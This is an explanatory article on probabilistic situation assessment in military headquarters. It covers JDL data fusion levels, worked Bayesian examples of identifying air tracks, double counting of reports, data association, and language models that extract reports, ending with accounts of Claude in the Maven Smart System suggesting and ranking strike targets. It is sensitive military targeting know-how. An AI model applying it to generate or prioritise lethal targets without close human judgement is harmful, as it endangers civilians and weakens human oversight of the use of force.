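# AI-assisted military situation assessment and its human oversight

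## What situation assessment is and what a probabilistic model adds

Situation assessment means putting reports in context to estimate who is present, what they are doing and what they may do next. In a military headquarters, a staff officer on watch does this for the commander, using reports from radar crews, patrols, radio intercepts and neighbouring units. Some reports arrive late, some contradict each other, and a few may be enemy deception. Software has helped with parts of the job for decades, especially in air defence. Some of it is probabilistic, meaning that it assigns a probability to each possible explanation and updates those probabilities as reports come in, while a person still makes the decision.

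Suppose the officer works in air defence, close to a hostile neighbour. Radar picks up an aircraft heading in from the border, and the operators open a track (the running record of one detected object). The pilot does not answer the radio. According to that morning's intelligence summary, fighters were moving to an airfield near the border. An airliner due on roughly this route is twenty minutes late. All of this is compatible with an attack, but also with the late airliner having its radio tuned to the wrong frequency.

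### Assessment, awareness and data fusion

Situation awareness is a person's own understanding of the situation, which a situation assessment should support. The US National Academies, reviewing research on combat decision-making, singled out the 1988 definition by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley as perhaps the most succinct of many. Endsley describes three levels. Perception is noticing the elements, such as an aircraft and its height and speed. Comprehension is understanding what they mean together, for instance that the aircraft has left the civil airway. Projection is foreseeing what they will do next. A correct assessment does not improve an officer's awareness if nobody reads it, and an officer with good awareness may rightly distrust a bad assessment.

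Engineers work on the same problem in software, under the name data fusion. *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*, Steinberg's 2006 NATO keynote, defines data fusion as estimating or predicting the state of some aspect of the world from multiple data. The field's standard framework is the JDL model, named after the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US defence research committee. *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II*, by Llinas, Bowman and colleagues (2004), explains that the model sorts fusion into levels according to what the software estimates.

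| Level | What the process estimates | In the air-defence case |
|---|---|---|
| 0, signal assessment | Signals and features | A radar echo stands out from the noise |
| 1, object assessment | Single physical objects | One aircraft, with a position, speed and type |
| 2, situation assessment | Relationships among objects | The aircraft is flying with two others, under one controller |
| 3, impact assessment | Consequences for one's own side | What the aircraft could hit, and how soon |
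| 4, process refinement | How best to run the sensors and the fusion itself | Which radar to point at the aircraft next |

Situation assessment is the formal name of Level 2 in the JDL model, and it covers most of the officer's problem. But "who is present" also depends on identities, which Llinas and colleagues put at Level 1, and "what they may do next" overlaps with the outcome prediction that Steinberg put at Level 3. The levels need not run in order. Llinas and colleagues pointed out that software can run a Level 3 process directly on Level 1 estimates, and that an infantry brigade can be a single object at Level 1 and a structure of related parts at Level 2. The JDL levels also differ from Endsley's, which describe degrees of a person's understanding, whereas the JDL levels classify what a machine or a staff is estimating.

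Level 2 is harder than Level 1 because relationships do not follow from facts about individuals. Steinberg's example is that knowing someone is healthy, wealthy and wise does not tell you whom that person is married to. Similarly, perfect knowledge of five separate vehicles does not establish whether they form a unit. Relationships can also be used to infer the presence of objects that no sensor has detected. A fire-control radar normally belongs to a surface-to-air missile battery, and a battery has launchers, so detecting the radar is evidence of launchers nearby. But the radar could be a decoy, or the launchers could have moved, so Steinberg attached a probability to each hypothesis about a relationship.

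Fusion software also has to estimate how reliable each source is, along with whatever the source reports. An enemy radar's signals reveal its identity and position to anyone listening, as Steinberg observed, generally with no attempt to deceive. Decoys, deceptive jamming and propaganda are meant to mislead, and news outlets may be biased.

### Hypotheses, odds and calibration

A hypothesis is one candidate explanation. Keep two for the moment: the aircraft is attacking, or it is a civil flight. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before a given piece of evidence counts, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest in odds form:

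posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 20 of the tracks that come in like this one are attackers. The prior is then 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that 60% of attackers ignore a radio call, compared with 10% of civil pilots. Silence is six times as probable from an attacker, so the likelihood ratio is 6. The posterior odds are 6 to 19, which is a probability of 6/25, or 24%. The silence has made an attack nearly five times as probable as it was, but the aircraft is still about three times as likely to be civil as to be an attacker.

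The result depends heavily on the prior. If the officer had started at 30% because of the intelligence about the fighters, the same silence would have raised the estimate to 72%. Two officers with different priors can therefore disagree about the aircraft even if they agree on how strong the silence is as evidence.

Anyone can do this arithmetic by hand for one report and two hypotheses. Software saves labour when there are dozens of each, but the larger benefit of a model is probably that it makes the assumptions explicit. When an officer says only "probably hostile", colleagues can't tell whether the officer started from a high prior or gave too much weight to the silence. With a model, they can challenge the 5%, the 60% and the 10% separately.

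Probabilities can also be scored against what happens. A model is well calibrated if things turn out true about as often as its probabilities imply. For example, of the tracks it gives a 24% chance of being attackers, about 24 in every 100 should turn out to be attackers. Without a record of the model's calibration, a commander has no good reason to treat 24% differently from 10% or 50%.

The model cannot remove all uncertainty about what an enemy will do, however much data the staff collects. In its review of AI decision support for commanders, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguished predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Physics largely determines where an aircraft will be in two minutes, but not what its pilot intends. For predictions about people, CSET found that both accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. A well-built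 model will often return a probability such as 40%, which may be the best answer available.

### The people involved, and the line between an aid and a weapon

Getting from a radar echo to an order involves five roles. The analyst weighs the sources and proposes hypotheses to consider, the operator works at the console and reads the output, and the commander decides. The data owner controls the feeds and archives that go into the software, and the developer builds and maintains it. One person may hold two of these roles, but each role carries different powers. A developer can change the 10% in the example above without any commander noticing, and a data owner can replace a radar feed with one that produces more false echoes.

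Much of the work takes place before the commander sees anything. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cites an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. CSET accordingly recommends spreading the duties, with commanders setting the time, place and context in which their units may use a system, operators involved in lethal operations passing examinations on it, and units appointing an officer to record its flaws and its users' mistakes.

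A decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends options while a person keeps the formal decision. Nadibaidze and colleagues sorted such systems by function into those that describe, those that predict and those that prescribe a course of action, and noted that many do more than one. An autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once someone has activated it. The difference doesn't depend on sophistication, since a fairly crude device can be an autonomous weapon and a platform that fuses satellite imagery for a whole theatre of war can be a decision-support system.

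That definition requires only that a human formally make the decision, which an officer who approves every recommendation in a few seconds still does. Nadibaidze and colleagues warned that having a human in the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of human involvement. They were also wary of the word "support", because it presumes that the software helps. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there is also still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

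### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented current platform is the US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It descends from Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017 to use computer vision to sort through drone video that people had been reviewing manually. The system now combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). It also identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and proposes courses of action, and since late 2024 it has included a large language model. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) also lists troop records, logistics and supply-chain status as inputs. The government owns the platform, a contractor runs it, and the Defense Department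 owns the data. About 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 did by September, according to a senior official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Between those dates, the US air campaign against Iran struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, and the sites hit included a school in Minab. The Marine Corps extended accounts from 1 October to authorised personnel at every echelon of the commands its order covers, and the Coast Guard included Maven in its plans in November, according to *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

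Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported that Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, so not all of its 100,000 users are assessing a battlefield. Maven is also the best-documented system only in relative terms. Officials talk freely about what goes into it and how fast it is, but the number of targets struck doesn't measure how often the assessments were right. Nadibaidze and colleagues found it hard to establish from outside which techniques such systems contain or what part they played in a particular use of force. The Pentagon may be becoming less open. Experts quoted by Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, urged it to publish more about its AI office, now the Super Intelligence Office, as the office had done under its old name.

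### Three things "adaptive" can mean

People who sell or buy military software often call it adaptive. The word can refer to three different events, all of which can be illustrated with the example of the silent aircraft.

A state update re-estimates the situation from new reports without changing the model. Any model that takes in reports does this continually. Suppose the aircraft now leaves the civil airway and descends, which according to the model is four times as probable if the aircraft is an attacker as if it is not. The odds of an attack go from 6:19 to 24:19, and the probability rises from 24% to 56%. This assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, which needs checking.

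A parameter update is a change to the model's numbers. Suppose jamming along the border has disrupted civil radios for a week, and the developer raises the assumed share of civil pilots who fail to answer from 10% to 30%. Silence is now only twice as probable from an attacker as from a civil pilot. For the same silent aircraft and the same prior, the model gives a probability of a little under 10% that the aircraft is an attacker, instead of 24%.

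A structural change adds or removes hypotheses, variables or links, or replaces the whole model. Suppose the staff realises that friendly drones fly this route and almost never answer a radio call. The developer adds a "friendly drone" hypothesis, moves 10 percentage points of prior probability to it from the civil hypothesis, and sets its chance of silence at 90%. With the original radio figures for the other hypotheses, the probability of an attack after the silence is now 15%. The most likely explanation, at 44%, is a friendly drone, which was not a hypothesis in the old model.

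The difference matters for oversight because a test covers only one method of turning reports into probabilities. A state update applies that method to new reports, as the tests did. Parameter updates and structural changes replace the method, and the calibration record applies only to the old one. If a commander's approval rested on tests of the version that gave 24%, it does not extend to the versions that give 10% or 15%. Either of those may be better, but nobody can know until someone tests them.

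Software may lower its estimate of a radar's reliability during a night because the radar's readings keep conflicting with all the other data. This is a state update if the radar's reliability was one of the model's uncertain variables when testers examined the model. If an engineer edits the estimate, that is a parameter update, even if the new number is the same one the software would have reached.

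Oversight cannot keep a tested model accurate just by forbidding changes to it, because the conditions it describes also change. The jamming in the example made the old 10% wrong whether or not anyone corrected it. This kind of change is called drift. CSET warned that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and a model can end up in such a setting without any change to its code. Project Maven's planners expected this and intended from the start to keep retraining the algorithms on better data. Each retraining changes at least the model's numbers, so a staff that wants its model to be both current and tested has to keep testing it. CSET accordingly recommended recertifying units at regular intervals and passing their performance figures back to the data scientists and evaluators.

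## Building the model and calculating probabilities from reports

The arithmetic for the silent aircraft fitted on one line because there were two hypotheses and one piece of evidence. Real assessments involve dozens of variables that influence each other. Developers usually organise them in a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. The graph keeps the number of probabilities manageable. Twenty yes-or-no variables can combine in about a million ways, and no expert can supply a million probabilities. If each variable depends directly on at most three others, twenty tables of at most eight rows are enough.

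### Hypotheses, evidence, links and tables

The developer and the analyst begin by listing the hypotheses. Ben-Bassat (2013), in *Taxonomy, Structure and Implementation of Evidential Reasoning Models*, required the values of each variable to exclude one another and cover every possibility. Where they don't, the developer has to split the variable. For example, an enemy may attack with tanks, helicopters and parachutists at once, so each type of thrust needs its own yes-or-no variable instead of a single "type of thrust" variable that allows only one answer. Ben-Bassat also called a rich set of plausible hypotheses the hallmark of a good assessor. This matters mathematically because leaving a hypothesis off the list amounts to giving it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise.

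The next step is to choose evidence variables, which should be observable and more probable under some hypotheses than under others. *Network Engineering for Complex Belief Networks* (Mahoney and Laskey, 2013; first published in 1996) describes doing this for a US military model. Users would report a possible unit at some place and time, and the software would estimate what type of unit it was, how long it would stay and where it would go next. The model had about 50 variables for each type of unit. To find out which ones mattered, the team measured how much the estimate changed when they supplied each piece of evidence alone. For the time a Scud missile battery would stay put, the battery's current activity scored 36, the activity of the unit it supported scored 20, and the reported number of launchers scored close to zero. Experts reviewed these rankings, and the team corrected the model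 where they found inconsistencies. Testing variables one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination, so the team would have needed to sample combinations separately.

The third step is to draw the links. Arrows normally run from cause to effect, so "hostile" points to "does not reply". Ben-Bassat found that probabilities are usually easier to obtain from experts in this direction. The share of hostile aircraft that fail to reply depends mostly on their equipment and orders, whereas the share of non-replying aircraft that are hostile also depends on how many hostile aircraft are around that week. When two causes could explain the same observation, evidence for one weakens the case for the other. In Ben-Bassat's example, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely as the reason for a ringing alarm. Similarly, a report of jamming partly explains an aircraft's silence.

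A missing arrow in the network is also an assumption. If two pieces of evidence are connected only through the hypothesis, the developer is assuming that once you know whether the aircraft is hostile, learning one piece doesn't help you predict the other. It's worth spending as much time checking the missing arrows as the existing ones, which reviewers tend to focus on.

The last and most tedious step is filling in the probability tables. Data would be the best source, but Das, who wrote *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* at Australia's defence research organisation, observed that a relevant database rarely exists for practical problems. Experts therefore usually have to estimate the probabilities. If a variable has three parents (variables that point to it), each with five possible states, an expert must answer a separate question for each of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 probability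 distributions. Das pointed out that boredom and fatigue alone will make the later answers inconsistent with the earlier ones. Some of the questions are also nearly meaningless, such as when the expert in his example about companies has to imagine staff with very high morale, very little training and hopeless managers.

With Das's method, the expert assesses only combinations they find natural. The expert fixes one parent's state, fills in the other parents' states most likely to accompany it, and gives a probability distribution for that case. For three parents with five states each, the expert provides 15 such distributions and a weight for each parent, and an algorithm fills in the rest of the table with weighted averages. Developers have used the software extensively on defence networks. Das conceded, however, that the method is hard to validate because independent figures for comparison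 rarely exist.

An older shortcut, the noisy-OR, needs only one probability per cause. Suppose a mistuned radio silences a civil aircraft with probability 0.8 and jamming silences it with probability 0.5. If both are present, the probability of silence is 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9. This works only when the causes act independently, which Das found they rarely do in the networks he was interested in.

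Mahoney and Laskey advised building the model in stages. Their first prototype covered a few types of unit at a single moment and used simple placeholders for the missing parts. For example, a two-state variable, "terrain suitable or not", stood in for a terrain database until the rest worked.

### An air track, with numbers

This example uses a new aircraft and new invented numbers. In this sector, 2% of tracks are hostile and the rest are civil. The defenders send a coded radio query that a working transponder answers automatically. A hostile aircraft fails to answer with probability 0.95, and a civil one with probability 0.05. A hostile aircraft flies outside the air lane with probability 0.8, and a civil one with probability 0.1. The small network has one hypothesis variable (hostile or civil) with arrows to two evidence variables (whether the aircraft answers and whether it flies outside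 the lane).

| Evidence counted | Likelihood ratio | Odds, hostile to civil | Probability of hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 2 to 98 | 0.02 |
| No identification reply | 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 | 38 to 98 | 0.28 |
| Outside the air lane | 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 | 304 to 98 | 0.76 |
| A copy of the air-lane report, counted as new | 8 | 2,432 to 98 | 0.96 |

A silent aircraft is 28% likely to be hostile, though many people would guess 95% because 95% of hostile aircraft are silent. The probability is lower because civil aircraft are so much more common that even their rare failures produce more silent aircraft than there are silent hostile ones. Of 10,000 tracks, 200 are hostile and 9,800 are civil. About 152 of the hostile tracks and 49 of the civil ones are both silent and outside the lane, so an aircraft with both signs is hostile in 152 cases out of 201, or 76%.

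If the same software is used in a quieter sector where the prior is 0.002, only 20 of the 10,000 tracks are hostile. About 15 of those show both signs, as do 50 civil aircraft, so the probability that a track showing both signs is hostile is 0.23. The radar, the transponders and the pilots' behaviour are unchanged. Staff who copy a model from one place to another therefore have to check where the prior came from, and changing it during an operation is a parameter update like any other.

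The 0.76 depends on several other assumptions that are easy to get wrong. The network has no arrow between the two pieces of evidence, so it treats them as independent given whether the aircraft is civil or hostile. But an electrical fault can knock out a civil aircraft's transponder and its navigation together. If 30% of silent civil aircraft are outside their lane, instead of 10%, the second likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 2.7, and the probability that the aircraft is hostile falls to 0.51.

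The list of hypotheses may also be too short, as it was for the silent aircraft until the staff thought of friendly drones. If 2% of the tracks here, taken from the civil share, are friendly military aircraft that fail to reply half the time and fly outside the lane 90% of the time, the probability that the aircraft is hostile drops to 0.52. Mahoney and Laskey wanted the finished software to include a filter that would warn users of situations outside the model's scope. Such a filter is sensible, but if it looks for reports that are improbable under every listed hypothesis, it would miss the friendly aircraft here because "hostile" explains its behaviour quite well, so somebody on the staff has to think of friendly aircraft.

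Deception makes a well-behaved track more likely to be hostile. With the original figures, an aircraft that replies correctly and keeps to its lane has about one chance in 4,200 of being hostile. If half of all attackers imitate airliners perfectly, the chance is about 1.2%, fifty times higher. An enemy who learns which signs the model uses has a reason to fake them, so these likelihoods are less stable than a transponder's failure rate, for example.

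The expert who said 0.05 and 0.1 probably didn't know them that exactly. If the share of civil aircraft that fail to reply is anywhere from 0.02 to 0.10, and the share outside the lane anywhere from 0.05 to 0.20, the final probability could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.94. Reporting only "0.76" hides this uncertainty. Druzdzel (2013), in *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, proposed accepting whatever an expert is willing to state, including rough comparisons such as "A is more likely than B", and deriving from it a range of values for each probability. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) describes building a network of about 30 variables and likewise treats sensitivity to errors in the assessed probabilities as part of that work. An officer given the range of 0.44 to 0.94 for the air track would at least know that better data on civil aircraft is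 worth having before anyone acts.

### Double counting

The last row of the table shows the effect of counting one report twice. This can easily happen when a coastal radar crew reports that the aircraft has left the lane and a nearby ship relays the message, so headquarters receives it again under the ship's name. The probability that the aircraft is hostile then rises from 0.76 to 0.96, although nobody has seen anything new.

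Messages can also return to their senders. Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, describes two agents passing one estimate back and forth, each treating what comes back as new information. Their stated uncertainty shrinks towards zero, although they have only one independent piece of data. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) calls the result "rumor propagation". The exact remedy is to track where every piece of information came from, so that software can remove the information two estimates share before combining them.

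However, removing duplicate copies of an estimate requires the original. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) describes a network in which one early estimate reaches a later point by several paths. The software can subtract the surplus copies exactly only if the early estimate also arrives directly. Military reports often lack the information needed for this. An officer may send up only a summary, and *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) notes that a report's metadata rarely reveals which other reports influenced it.

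Most dependent reports share only some of their errors. Two operators watching the same radar screen can make separate mistakes, but a fault in the radar misleads both. If errors are normally distributed with correlation ρ, *k* reports are worth *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent ones. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives the equivalent for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 3 independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1 if they are copies.

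The popular rule "count each source once" can also be wrong. Shao and colleagues measured the average squared distance between different rules' results and the exact answer. At a correlation of 0.3, using only the first report from each source gave an error of 0.0235, against 0.0092 for counting every report in full. At 0.6, using only the first report was more accurate, with an error of 0.0117 against 0.0209. A staff that has no idea how dependent its reports are can't know which rule is better.

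In the air track example, suppose the second report of the aircraft outside its lane comes from another operator at the same radar and adds about a quarter of the weight of an independent report. Its likelihood ratio is then the fourth root of 8, or about 1.7, which raises the probability that the aircraft is hostile from 0.76 to 0.84. Ignoring the second report would leave the probability at 0.76, and counting it in full would raise it to 0.96.

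When the correlation between position estimates is unknown, engineers often fuse them with covariance intersection, which does not assume that the estimates are independent. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), this method avoids overconfidence with a modest loss of accuracy. The book also recommends continuously comparing actual errors with the stated uncertainty. If the errors are persistently too large, the designers have overlooked a dependence, a timing error or something else in the noise model.

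In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) used software to look for copies among 200,000 English news articles. They linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet, which is a lower bound because many articles' counterparts were missing from the sample. Their text matching caught 92% of reprints with ordinary edits, but none of the copies that language models had reworded. Text matching would probably also miss an intelligence summary that paraphrases a radar report.

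Language models that read such reports can also be fooled. In the same study, the small model phi4 accepted 21% of false claims about invented people after one report and 90% after three identical reprints. A note that all the reprints came from one wire story barely helped phi4, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims once it had the note. When Shao and colleagues told two stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, exactly how dependent the reports were, both weighted them almost perfectly. Adding an instruction to count each source once made both worse when the reports were independent. The models can therefore do the calculation when they are given the exact dependence, but nobody in a headquarters can supply those figures, and the result does not show whether the models would notice a hidden dependence. Adding more models does not solve this problem. *Evidence Integration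 in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents with the same model family, document collection or upstream tool may provide much less independent information than their three messages appear to contain.

The case of the Iraqi informant known as Curveball shows the danger of relying on one source. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, a US commission named reliance on him, and the failure to scrutinise his claims, as the "primary reason" that American agencies misjudged Iraq's biological weapons programmes. The National Security Archive notes that others had already cast serious doubt on his credibility. A formula for correlated reports would not have fixed this alone. The analysts also needed to assign a meaningful probability to the hypothesis that he was lying, because if he was, further reports from him would add almost nothing.

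### When nobody knows how many units there are

So far there has been one aircraft, and everyone agreed which reports were about it. *Network Fragments* (Laskey and Mahoney, 2013; first published in 1997) describes a harder case, in which an intelligence analyst is mapping an enemy's air defences. Report R1, several hours old, places a Straight Flush radar in one area. This radar normally belongs to a battery of SA6 surface-to-air missiles. Report R2 is an image showing a unit of unknown type somewhere else. Report R3, which has just come in, is another Straight Flush signal. This radar could be anywhere in an area that includes the unit in R2 but hardly overlaps with the area from R1.

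R2 and R3 may well be reports of the same battery. R1 and R3 are unlikely to be reports of one battery that stayed in place, but a single battery could have moved in the hours between them. R3 could also be the first report of another battery. The analyst then has to consider how the batteries group into regiments and what they are defending. Because batteries in a regiment are typically spaced so that their coverage overlaps a little, the answer to one question affects the others.

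A single fixed network can't represent this. Fixed networks, which Laskey and Mahoney call template models, work well in medicine, where every patient has the same list of possible symptoms and diseases and only the values differ. The analyst's problem can involve one battery today and six tomorrow. The relevant variables also depend on the type of unit, because radar mode is strong evidence of what a missile battery is doing but means nothing for a unit without a radar. A developer could build a network with room for twenty batteries, but most of it would usually go unused, and it would be too small if more than twenty appeared. It would also still need a way to decide which report belongs in which slot.

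Laskey and Mahoney store knowledge in network fragments, which are small pieces of a network about a few related variables. A fragment holds the probability tables for some of its variables, called resident variables, and relies on other fragments for the rest, called input variables. One fragment might cover how well a location supports a battery's mission, a second how well it supports the battery's current activity, and a third how that activity affects the length of its stay. The software copies the fragments it needs, fills in the unit's name and the time, and joins the fragments wherever they share a variable.

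Two of those fragments influence the same variable, the quality of the location, so the developer has to specify how to combine them. Laskey and Mahoney used a method related to the noisy-OR in which, roughly, a poor score on either count is enough to make the location quality poor. The software also has to check that the joined arrows never form a loop, since a variable can't be its own cause. For a unit of unknown type, it retrieves one set of fragments for each candidate type. Variables that don't apply, such as the radar mode of a unit with no radar, get the value "NA".

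Mahoney and Laskey (2013), in *Constructing Situation Specific Belief Networks*, describe how to assemble these pieces into a network for one question, aiming for the smallest network that still gives the right answer. In their example, an artillery battalion was last reported moving, an intercepted message suggests that one of its batteries is stationary, and it is raining hard. The staff wants to know whether the battalion will still be moving later and how suitable two locations are for the battery. The software starts from the reports and the questions and works backwards through the fragments to everything that could influence them. It makes a copy of the location fragment for each of the two locations. It then drops the variables for the units' missions, because no path between the reports and the questions runs through them, and includes their average effect in the remaining tables.

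The software can also add units that no report mentions, by the same reasoning used to infer launchers from a fire-control radar. After a report of one missile site, it may add other sites in the same battalion, a command post, and something nearby worth defending. Some of the units shown on a screen can therefore be inferred from reports of other units, with no report of their own.

Multi-entity Bayesian networks turn this approach into a general language. Their fragments are templates with blanks, so "speed of target *x* at time *t*" can refer to any target at any time. *Reference Model of Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks for Predictive Situation Awareness* (Park and Laskey, 2018) gives a small example in which the threat to a piece of infrastructure depends on how fast a target approaches. For one target and three moments, the software copies the templates into an ordinary Bayesian network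 with a variable for each moment. The same templates would work for ten targets. If the templates meet certain conditions, such as never producing a loop, the result is guaranteed to be a single consistent set of probabilities, although the numbers in the templates may still be inaccurate.

### Matching reports to units

The remaining difficulty is deciding which report refers to which unit, which engineers call data association. Three reports can be sorted into units in five ways: all from one unit, all from different units, or any two from one unit and the third from another. Ten reports can be sorted in 115,975 ways, even if none of them is a false alarm.

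*Hypothesis Management in Situation-Specific Network Construction* (Laskey, Mahoney and Wright, 2013; first published in 2001) considers a more realistic case with five companies of ground troops. Their roughly 80 vehicles might generate some 90 reports. There are over 2.5 million ways to pick four of those reports as a possible platoon, and over 2.1 million ways to pick a second platoon from the rest. But vehicles in a platoon usually stay close together. If the software considers only reports within a certain distance of each other, a cluster of ten vehicles gives just 210 candidate platoons. Simple rules pick out the most promising of these, and the software then builds a network to evaluate them properly.

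Each match becomes an uncertain variable in that network. When a second report arrives, it may refer to the platoon already on the map, to another platoon in the same company, or to a platoon in a different company. If it refers to the first platoon, statements about the type or activity of a second one are meaningless. Laskey and colleagues gave such statements the value "*", for "not relevant". The same value covers false alarms. When the probability of "*" for a supposed unit gets high, the software can delete the unit or merge it with a similar one.

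All of this trades accuracy for speed, and the distance rule in particular could cause errors. An enemy commander who knows about it can spread a platoon out so that the correct match never reaches the careful second stage. The version that Laskey and colleagues had implemented also kept only one candidate match for each uncertain report, with "false alarm" as the sole alternative. They defended the general approach by noting that commanders want to know the number, location, type and activity of the companies, and don't much care which vehicle produced which report. That defense holds as long as the rival matches lead to similar summaries. In the SA6 case they don't, because "one battery that moved" and "two batteries" are different threats, so the analyst should see both.

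*Enhanced Multi-Target Tracking in Dynamic Environments* (2024) describes the opposite error, in which a network of sensors gives one target several labels, so that a single aircraft appears as two or three. Engineers also call this double counting, although it inflates the number of objects rather than the weight of the evidence.

*An Application of Non-Monotonic Probabilistic Reasoning to Air Force Threat Correlation* (Laskey and Cohen, 2013), which dates from the 1980s, shows how much the answer can depend on one judgement. It describes a prototype built to help pilots avoid missile sites. The pilot knows of one site before take-off, and during the flight a radar signal indicates a site some distance away. This could be the known site in the same place, the known site after a move, or a new site. The software used belief functions, which work like probabilities except that some belief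 can stay uncommitted. In the paper's example, it gave 0.37 to a moved site, 0.30 to a new one and 0.09 to an unchanged one.

It also gave a high conflict score, about 0.41, because there was evidence against all three explanations. The two positions were further apart than a site was likely to move, and earlier intelligence had seemed too thorough to miss a second site. Above a threshold of 0.25, the software stopped combining reports and looked for a bad assumption. It chose to check for electronic countermeasures, meaning enemy jamming or false signals. Because of the result, it reduced the weight of the new radar signal by 40%, which brought the conflict score just below the threshold.

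Laskey and Cohen then changed one input, lowering belief in the thoroughness of the earlier intelligence from 0.7 to 0.3. The first pass now gave 0.51 to a new site and 0.11 to a moved one. The pilot's estimate of how many missile sites lay ahead therefore depended on an expert's opinion of how well the area had been searched beforehand. The example was a small demonstration with made-up inputs, but its treatment of conflict is worth copying. A model that averages contradictory reports will produce a moderate number and hide the fact that something is wrong, possibly because of enemy deception.

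### Situations that change over time

Two other kinds of model are common in this work, and both are simpler than a multi-entity network. A mixture model describes a spread of values as several overlapping clusters, each with its own centre, width and weight. Civil aircraft positions, for example, might cluster around three air lanes. By itself, a mixture model does not represent time, so it suits problems where each observation can be judged alone, such as whether a position is normal for a given airspace.

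A hidden Markov model adds time by treating the situation as being in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly, with a known probability of switching to another state at each step. Each state makes some observations more likely than others. Suppose a tracked aircraft is either patrolling or attacking, and the current probability that it is attacking is 0.10. Between radar sweeps, 5% of patrolling aircraft start an attack and 10% of attackers break off, so the probability before the next sweep is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135. If the aircraft then turns towards a friendly ship, which attackers are four times as likely to do as patrolling aircraft, the probability rises to 0.38. The model suits a single object that moves through a few stages, where the order of events matters.

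The two are often used together. Liu (2015), in *Mixture Modeling based Probabilistic Situation Awareness*, combined them in a simulation where a target moved through an area with three danger zones while a sensor took noisy measurements of its direction and distance. Liu used mixtures to encode an expert's knowledge of which positions and speeds are typical of "danger", "potential danger" and "safe", and tried two ways of following the situation over time. The first was a hidden Markov model of the situation alone. The second also tracked the target's position and speed, and inferred the danger from those.

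The plain hidden Markov model got the general course of events right, but it gave its highest probability of danger when the target only touched the edge of the third zone, and a lower one when the target passed through the centre of the second. The version that tracked the target gave a probability close to 1 every time the target entered a zone. The difference is probably because the first model carried forward only a label such as "safe" and discarded earlier information about the target's position. If position and speed are available, it makes sense to keep them in the model.

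Liu presented this as a toy experiment and did not compare either model with a multi-entity network, so it can't show which approach is best in general. Liu argued for the simpler models because experts need a lot of time to build a multi-entity network by hand, and the data to learn one automatically is seldom available. That argument is strong for one known aircraft or vessel. But neither of Liu's models can represent the possibility of a second target, so the analyst with three radar and image reports could use them only to follow each battery after matching the reports to batteries.

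## Using language models to read reports and propose assessments

The calculations so far started from tidy values such as "no identification reply", but real reports are mostly prose. A patrol writes that it heard tracked vehicles after dark, or a radar crew adds a remark to a log, and someone has to convert that into values a network can use. A large language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, can do this far faster than a staff. It can also write a whole assessment, including a probability, without using an explicit model.

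### What the language model does

The simplest task for a language model is extraction, or turning a sentence into a structured record. For example, "Track 41 gave no response to two interrogations" becomes an entry with a track number, a time and the value "no reply". A model can also summarise a night's messages, link records that list the same bridge under different spellings, rank sites by importance and draft options for the commander. Errors in ranking and drafting are harder to find than errors in extraction, because a reader can check an extracted value against the original sentence but has no equivalent text to check a ranked list against.

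Extraction errors can still make an assessment badly wrong. Suppose the log for the air track in the last section showed that the aircraft replied late, but the language model recorded "no reply". With the same invented figures, an aircraft that replies but flies outside its lane has a 0.9% chance of being hostile. The false entry raises the calculated chance to 76%, even though the arithmetic is correct.

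*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes a test of OpenAI, Google and Mistral models on 350 real reports about hacking groups, with an existing structured record of each report as the answer key. The models' output was inconsistent, and their confidence poorly predicted whether they were right. Those models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of current error rates, but a staff could run a similar test on its own archive.

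### What is known about Claude in Maven

The most discussed military example is the use of Claude, Anthropic's language model, in the Maven Smart System. Klare describes a combined system that can list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, rank them by strategic importance, and produce new lists after reviewing damage reports. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reports, citing the Washington Post, that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by priority. A later Decoder article, *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

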